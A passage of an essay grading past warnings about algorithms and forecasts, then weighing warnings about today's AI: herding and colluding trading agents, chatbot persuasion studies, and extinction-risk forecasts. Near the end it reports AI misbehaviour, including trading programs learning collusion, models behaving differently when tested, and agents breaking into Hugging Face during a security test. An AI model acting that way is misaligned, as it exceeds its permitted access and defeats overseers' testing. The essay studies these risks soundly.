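Some of the written answers are easier to grade. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, thought a Google search would probably turn into a dialogue by 2025, and he was right. Stowe Boyd, an industry analyst, predicted that teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas and that robotic vehicles would grow food on small urban farms. David Clark of MIT doubted that autonomous devices would be truly autonomous within 12 years, which was more accurate for most machines, though driverless taxis were running in several cities by then.

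### How other forecasters did

A poor record might still be normal for long-range forecasts. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser found little useful evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. Many old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and they often had little reason to be careful because nobody had planned to check the results.

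He also pointed out that a hit rate means nothing without some idea of how hard the questions were, since anyone can get a perfect score by making only safe predictions, such as that there will still be wars.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon reliably affected accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. That fits the early warnings about personalised pricing, which described the technology well but expected it to spread far too soon. In general, though, forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early.

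Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, then paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports and could check 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. By that rule, a prediction made at the end of 2013 about the end of 2025 has until August 2029 to come true, or until April 2028 if the date means the start of 2025. The people who expected net job losses may therefore still be proved right. Muehlhauser had doubts about this study too, partly because it treated every forecast as a guess about when something would first happen.

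Other reviewers have graded predictions by famous people. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, had a research firm, Arb Research, collect predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Dan Luu (2022), a programmer who writes about technology, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists.

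| Grader | Forecasters | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener | Happened by the end of the century | Under 50% |
| Mullins | 16 reports, 1964–2000 | Happened within 30% of the forecast period | 35% |
| Karnofsky | Isaac Asimov | Judged correct, leaving out unclear cases and near misses | 44% |
| Karnofsky | Arthur C. Clarke | The same | 47% |
| Karnofsky | Robert Heinlein | The same | 32% |
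| Luu | Patrick Dixon | Correct as written, with near misses counted as wrong | 10% |
| Luu | Ray Kurzweil | The same | 7% |
| Luu | Michio Kaku | The same | 3% |

Karnofsky thinks a record like Asimov's is respectable, because many of Asimov's predictions were far from obvious and were made 30 years or more ahead. Heinlein's record was much worse than it seems, since he got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Luu accuses Karnofsky of counting near misses as correct. He also objects that Arb gave credit for statements that something "may well" happen, which can hardly be false.

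If all the unclear cases and near misses count as wrong, Asimov's score falls from 44 to 35 percent, Clarke's from 47 to 40 and Heinlein's from 32 to 28. Even under this rule, which is harsher than Luu's because he drops the unclear cases, all three score far better than the futurists he graded. So the two men disagree partly about how to grade, but they also graded different people making different kinds of prediction. The grading standard alone can make a large difference. Luu found that the programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right as written, but seven or eight if a correct general direction is enough.

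The score for the warnings about algorithms also depends on whether "partly" counts. It is 82 percent if it does and 9 percent if it doesn't. Even so, comparing the critics with the futurists would be unfair to the futurists. Asimov was writing in 1964 about 2014, while Pariser and Citron were mostly describing things they believed were already happening, which should be easier.

Confidence is a separate matter from accuracy. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) also reviewed Kahn and Wiener's list. Karnofsky recounts that about 45 percent of the forecasts were accurate, and that Muehlhauser thought "very likely" meant 90 to 95 percent. Assigning each forecast a 90 percent probability gives a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than assigning each one 50 percent. Karnofsky replies that people can be badly overconfident and still have ideas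 worth hearing, and much the same could be said of Lewis.

Pessimism doesn't seem to make forecasts more accurate. In an informal review, Luu found that well-known pessimists did no better than optimists. His example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When that didn't happen, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

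### Why some warnings were exaggerated

One explanation is that people panic about every new medium. The psychologist Amy Orben argued in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that the fears once attached to radio came back with television, video games and social media, and that researchers start over each time. Adam Thierer (2013), a policy analyst who favours light regulation, made a similar case about "technopanics". The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis had already called the fears about privacy a moral panic in the survey on big data, citing Google's ability to track flu outbreaks as a reason to keep the data. But Google's flu estimates were far too high in the winter of 2012–13, and the company stopped publishing them in 2015.

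The media-panic theory fits the filter bubble, which repeated a fear Sunstein raised in 2001 but blamed algorithms. It fits the other warnings less well. Media panics tend to centre on children, whom none of the eleven claims mentions, and the alarm about trading followed an actual crash. A long history of false alarms is a reason to start out sceptical, but it can't distinguish the filter bubble from Robodebt, which did real harm.

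The historian Lee Vinsel (2021) has a different explanation, which he calls "criti-hype". Critics take a company's boasts about its product at face value and turn them into threats. This fits Pariser's warning and Slavin's use of the 60 percent figure for Netflix. Pariser assumed that Google's personalisation was as powerful as the company implied, but an audit later found that a month of searching and clicking made almost no difference. Even Morozov, who was suspicious of PredPol, called its early results impressive.

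Warnings about programs working badly tended to hold up better than warnings about programs working too well. Citron's claim that the software was bad at its job came true, and the credit errors and shrinking liquidity were real, but the all-powerful filter was not. Eleven claims are too few to establish this pattern, which may only reflect which harms are easier to detect. A wrongful debt leaves a letter and perhaps a court case, while a slow change in someone's opinions leaves almost no evidence.

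The last explanation is that vivid stories get rewarded. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, told Pew Research Center that robots and AI "make compelling stories for journalists" but give a false picture of what changes the economy. Tetlock's complaint that the media favour confident experts is consistent with this. Lewis gave his readers a hero and a villain, and Pariser opened with two searches for "BP" that were engaging to read about but very weak evidence.

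But accurate warnings can be vivid too. Citron wrote about cancer patients losing their health cover, and Madden compared Facebook in Myanmar to the radio in Rwanda. An anecdote seems to be a bad sign only when no other evidence supports it. Citron backed hers with a count of more than 900 incorrect rules, whereas Pariser relied on an anecdote about two friends.

None of the three explanations covers every case. Criti-hype best fits the warnings about the filter bubble and recommender systems, and the appetite for stories probably explains why those warnings became so much better known than Citron's.

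### Did it matter who gave the warning?

Popular authors and speakers made seven of the eleven claims. Five came partly true, one failed and one is unresolved. Officials made two, both partly true. Legal scholars made the other two, one of which came partly true and the other fully true. The scholars had the best record, but a single different verdict would change the ranking.

Outside the list, specialists look better, since some of them described the problems with face recognition and shared pricing software years before most people had heard of either. But Frey and Osborne were specialists too, and they rated truck drivers as likely to be automated and writers as unlikely, which so far seems to be the reverse of what has happened.

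The officials' good record is partly due to their caution. The White House said that big data "could" enable discrimination, which would have been hard to get wrong. The Foresight report's warning of periodic illiquidity was more specific and deserves more credit. Similarly, Fye and colleagues found that government technology forecasts needed more interpretation than those from other sources but had about the same success rate.

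Other studies also fail to show that experts are reliably better. In Mullins's sample, forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for those based on numerical trends, though nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report. Luu found that the most accurate predictors had deep knowledge of their subject, while the worst applied one or two big ideas to everything, which matches the difference between Citron and Slavin. But he picked the accurate predictors from memory, already knowing that they had done well, and he says this may have biased the result.

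### When a false alarm is worth it

Accuracy may be the wrong way to grade these warnings. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) states that accuracy is "not necessarily required for a successful forecast". The forecasting consultant John Vanston thinks that a forecast is valuable if it leads to better decisions, and that the best forecasts often don't come true because somebody acts on them.

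Careful warnings often achieve nothing. Lawyers objected to the rules behind both Robodebt and MiDAS, and both governments used them anyway. When calm, accurate advice can't stop schemes like those, more alarmist warnings can seem justified.

There is some arithmetic behind this. A precaution is worth paying for if

p × e × H > C

where p is the chance of the harm without the precaution, e is the share of the harm it would prevent, H is the cost of the harm and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose an independent review of a new benefits program costs £2 million, and a serious failure would cost £200 million. If the review prevents half the damage, it pays for itself whenever the chance of failure is above 2 percent.

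If each program has a 5 percent chance of disaster, 20 such programs would produce one disaster on average. Reviewing all 20 would cost £40 million and save £100 million, but 19 of the 20 warnings would look like false alarms afterwards.

This is a good argument for cheap checks, such as the audits Morozov wanted. It is a much weaker argument for exaggeration, because the calculation is only reliable if p is roughly right. If the true chance of failure is 1 percent and a critic persuades everyone that it is 50 percent, the government spends £2 million on each review to save £1 million on average.

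False alarms can also do harm beyond wasting money. A city that rejected every risk score because of the dispute over COMPAS might keep relying on judges who jail more people than a program would, with no fewer missed court dates. And someone who gets the mechanism wrong in a warning can recommend the wrong remedy, as Pariser later thought he had done.

In Australia, a review would have cost the government money, while the people who received the false debts bore much of the harm. An agency that considers only its own budget will check too little, even if it estimates the risk perfectly.

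### The warnings nobody remembers

The eleven claims are a biased sample because they come largely from bestsellers, talks and official reports that people still discuss. Bold claims are more likely to become famous, which probably makes the critics look worse than they were. But people also remember a warning more easily after a disaster has matched it, and Citron's article might be less well known today if Robodebt and MiDAS had worked.

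Selecting from one person's predictions causes the same problem. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 20 right has a hit rate of 4 percent, but can still present an impressive list of 20 successes.

A fairer test would take a random sample of everything a few newspapers and law journals published about algorithms between 2010 and 2015, and have people grade the claims without knowing who wrote them. It would also need to include reassuring claims, such as Clegg's about Meta's algorithms, since those can go beyond the evidence too.

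The roboticist Rodney Brooks avoids this problem with his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. Brooks (2019) is the first of 32 annual reviews he plans to write, and he leaves the original text unchanged, including the typos.

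## What does the record imply for warnings about today's AI?

Central bankers now warn that AI agents could all react to news in the same way and deepen a fall in prices. These agents carry out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Haldane said something similar about trading programs in 2011, so finance is a good place to examine what the old record adds to a new warning.

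### Agents that sell together

The fullest version of the warning is *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. She said AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals drift from the original ones. She also said trading firms had so far used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank is experimenting with simulations to learn what makes agents herd. Breeden raised the possibility of a kill switch that would stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

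In April the Bank had rejected a charge from members of parliament that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Seers (2026), also for Reuters, described Breeden's speech as a potential shift because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough.

Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, first raised the risks of AI trading in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). In October 2025 he told MPs that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

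Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, spoke the same month. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his argument that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data could respond alike, so one shared flaw or manipulated input might disrupt a whole market. He too said firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. He also worried that customers' AI agents might detect signs of strain at a bank and move deposits out before anyone could respond. This could do more lasting harm than a flash crash, since a bank that runs out of cash may not recover.

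In a Federal Reserve survey, 87 percent of contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists the worries as cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a slump in AI earnings, so the figure provides little evidence about herding.

Most of these warnings are worded with "could", so they will be hard to grade. They are still forecasts, because Breeden and Barr were describing a use of AI that had barely begun, whereas Haldane was explaining a crash that had already happened. Haldane's forecast of shrinking liquidity has held up better than his fear of lasting damage, so sudden gaps in trading are the safer prediction for AI agents too, unless something important has changed since 2010.

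### Programs that learn to collude

People no longer devise every trading strategy. The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in May 2010 followed a rule that a person had chosen. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) explains that programs using reinforcement learning find their own strategies by trial and error. Inspecting the code would show how such a program learns but not what it has learned.

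Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji put such programs into a simulated market. Each program keeps a table of what it expects to earn from each action in each situation. Leaving out future payoffs, it updates an entry like this:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest result

Suppose a trading program gives each new result a weight of 0.1, and estimates that it will earn £100 from trading aggressively and £80 from trading cautiously. One unlucky aggressive trade loses £200, so the first estimate drops to £70 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200) and the program switches to caution. Because it experiments less over time, it may never try aggressive trading often enough to correct the estimate. If every program switches to caution in this way, they compete less and all earn more than they would in a competitive market.

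In the simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), whether and how trading programs colluded depended on how noisy the market was. When there was little noise, each program held back because it had learned that pushing the price past a certain point would set off aggressive trading by the others. When the market was noisy, they colluded in a less sophisticated way, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At middling levels of noise, they did not collude. Dou, Goldstein and Ji stress that the collusion arose "without agreement, communication, or intent", whereas regulators normally look for evidence of these.

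Dou's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes a second model, in which the programs can also plan ahead. Goldstein reports that they learned to buy together when a share's value rose, push the price above that value, and sell to traders following the trend.

The first model describes a steady charge on other investors, which is closer to Lewis's complaint than to Haldane's. The second produces the volatility that central banks fear. Goldstein thinks the results should carry over to real markets, because programs can't detect whether they are in an experiment. That reasoning is fair for programs this simple, but the experimental market is simple too. Breeden also cites evidence that some advanced models behave differently when people test them. Goldstein says researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms, so nobody can check whether such collusion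 is already happening.

### A crash replayed with AI advisers

Another change is that millions of people may soon take financial advice from a handful of AI models. Saurabh Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated this in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026). He estimated how many independent opinions such a crowd would really hold:

E = 1 / ((1 − h) × (r + (1 − r) × H))

E is the effective number of independent investors. H, the sum of the providers' squared market shares, measures how concentrated the providers are and equals 1 for a monopoly. The share of the models' views that is common to every provider is r, and the share of an agent's view that comes from the client's own circumstances is h. With H at 0.66 (from current chatbot use), r at 0.48 and h at 0.4, E is about 2, so millions of clients would be equivalent to about two independent investors. Even with very many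 tiny providers, E would rise only to 3.5.

In Kohli's simulation, the agents' shared opinions mostly made them crowd into and out of the same individual shares, and had almost no effect on market-wide selling. The whole market fell because of automatic safety rules. Suppose a client's agent keeps the portfolio's volatility at or below 12 percent a year. If volatility doubles to 24 percent, the agent sells half the shares. The agents all measure volatility from the same prices, so they sell together, which makes prices even more volatile.

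Kohli replayed past falls in the share prices of 20 large American companies, with agents managing 10 percent of the market. The remedies in the last column are to vary the settings of safety rules between clients, spread sales over several days, and cap the agents' share of trading in a crisis.

| Episode | Fall without agents | Change with agents | Change with agents and remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
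| 1998 | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper | 0.7 points deeper |
| 2008 | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower | 1.1 points shallower |
| 2011 | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper | 0.3 points deeper |
| 2020 | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper | 2.5 points deeper |

The agents made fast crashes worse. In the slow decline of 2008 they sold early and had started buying again before the bottom.

These numbers depend heavily on the model. Its other investors can't anticipate the agents' selling. If they could, they might step in to buy, which might soften a crash, or sell first, which might deepen it. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and the 10 percent share is an assumption, since nobody has data on such agents at scale.

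The result is still useful because it shows that two remedies have different effects. Making clients use a wider range of AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, while the three changes to the safety rules together cut the worst of it by 63 percent. The wider range helped only when a single provider went wrong. False information fed to a provider with 80 percent of the agents pushed the market down by about 1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent when the provider was one of ten equal ones. A regulator who only counted AI companies might therefore choose the wrong remedy, as Pariser did.

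### Election fakes and persuasive chatbots

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because AI had made fakes easy to produce. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary.

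*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, reviewed a year of cases and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. One candidate with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his own voice to speak to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive deepfakes cheaply without AI, by editing a video or hiring an impersonator. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, counted 16 viral AI fakes in Britain's 2024 general election and found no evidence that they affected the result.

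A list of known fakes omits undetected ones, and neither study measured votes. American regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited automated calls within weeks of the New Hampshire case, which may have averted some harm, but nobody has shown that it did. On this evidence, the forecast that AI fakes would swamp elections did not come true in 2024. It failed because it made the familiar mistake of assuming that a shortage of convincing lies had been holding propagandists back.

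*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models in conversations about political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent, and good instructions increased it by as much as 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual, the main worry of Pariser's generation, made much less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

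*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real campaigns. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. The shifts in Canada and Poland were about 10 points.

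The volunteers in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to get its opponents' supporters to do so. But people now consult chatbots by choice, and a company could change its chatbot's political arguments without users noticing. Large randomised experiments already support the warning about chatbot persuasion, which was not true of the filter bubble warning in 2011. They show that chatbots can change opinions, but not yet that anyone has used one to swing an election.

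### Forecasts with numbers attached

Many AI forecasts now include probabilities and dates, which almost none of the early critics supplied. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, and 80 experts, many of them specialists in a particular risk. They spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent.

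The institute scored the questions that could be settled by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both badly underestimated AI. Across three standard tests of AI models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. AI won Olympiad gold by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Those two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have earned. Both groups overestimated progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so their errors on AI don't simply reflect a general doubt about new technology.

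A later panel also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In a study published in 2025, the institute asked biologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most said after 2030, but testers found that a model had already done it by April 2025. The median expert thought that reaching that level would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

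The early critics often overestimated what software could do, so their record suggests discounting claims about a program's abilities. These forecasters underestimated what AI could do. Anyone who discounted claims about AI in 2022 because critics had overestimated the filter bubble would have made worse predictions than someone who ignored that history.

However, someone who predicts AI progress correctly may still be wrong about its dangers. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the questions whose deadlines had passed and how much they worried about extinction.

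### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case for learning from the past in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to describe technologies like electricity, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between better AI methods, useful products, and adoption by organisations, and they expect slow adoption to limit the speed of change. They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose drastic controls designed to stop a superintelligence.

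Much of the record supports warnings about today's AI. Robodebt, for instance, did its damage through a government's choices rather than any advance in software. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would read scans better within five years, perhaps ten. Software became very good at reading many scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists, whose job includes much more than that.

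One objection is that AI is improving quickly. Breeden cites estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. In two years, tasks would become about 11 times as long at the first rate and 64 times as long at the second. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that completing longer tasks on a test doesn't mean AI has changed the economy. Scott Alexander, replying to them in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), pointed out that doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to reorganise.

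Another objection is that agents can do things nobody asked for. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents undergoing a security test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Safety researchers had long warned about this kind of failure. Slow adoption offers little protection against a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it.

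The early 2010s are a good guide to harms that grow as more organizations use a system. A biased hiring tool, for example, does widespread harm only if thousands of employers adopt it, which takes time and produces complaints along the way. The period contains almost no cases comparable to a cyberattack or an engineered virus, which needs only one capable system and one person or agent to misuse it.

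### What past cases cannot settle

Most of the early harms could be corrected. Exchanges cancelled the one-cent trades, and Michigan refunded millions of dollars. The corrections often came late, and they were no remedy for the families of people who died after Robodebt, but the institutions survived and could change their rules. This kind of trial and error works only if someone is still able to learn from the first serious failure.

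Eleven warnings without a global catastrophe also don't show that the next one is safe. If each had carried the same independent 24 percent chance of catastrophe, all eleven would still have passed without one about 5 percent of the time, so the record can't confidently rule out chances much below 24 percent. Assuming equal chances also overstates the strength of this evidence, since nobody claimed that a filter bubble, for example, could kill everyone. Human extinction in particular could never appear in a record that people look back on, because nobody would be left to do so.

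None of this is evidence that the danger is large. A warning without precedent needs other support, such as experiments on what AI systems do, tests of whether safeguards hold, and near misses. Waiting to see who was right won't help much. If humanity reaches 2100, that will favour a forecast of 0.38 percent risk over one of 3 percent by a factor of only about 1.03.
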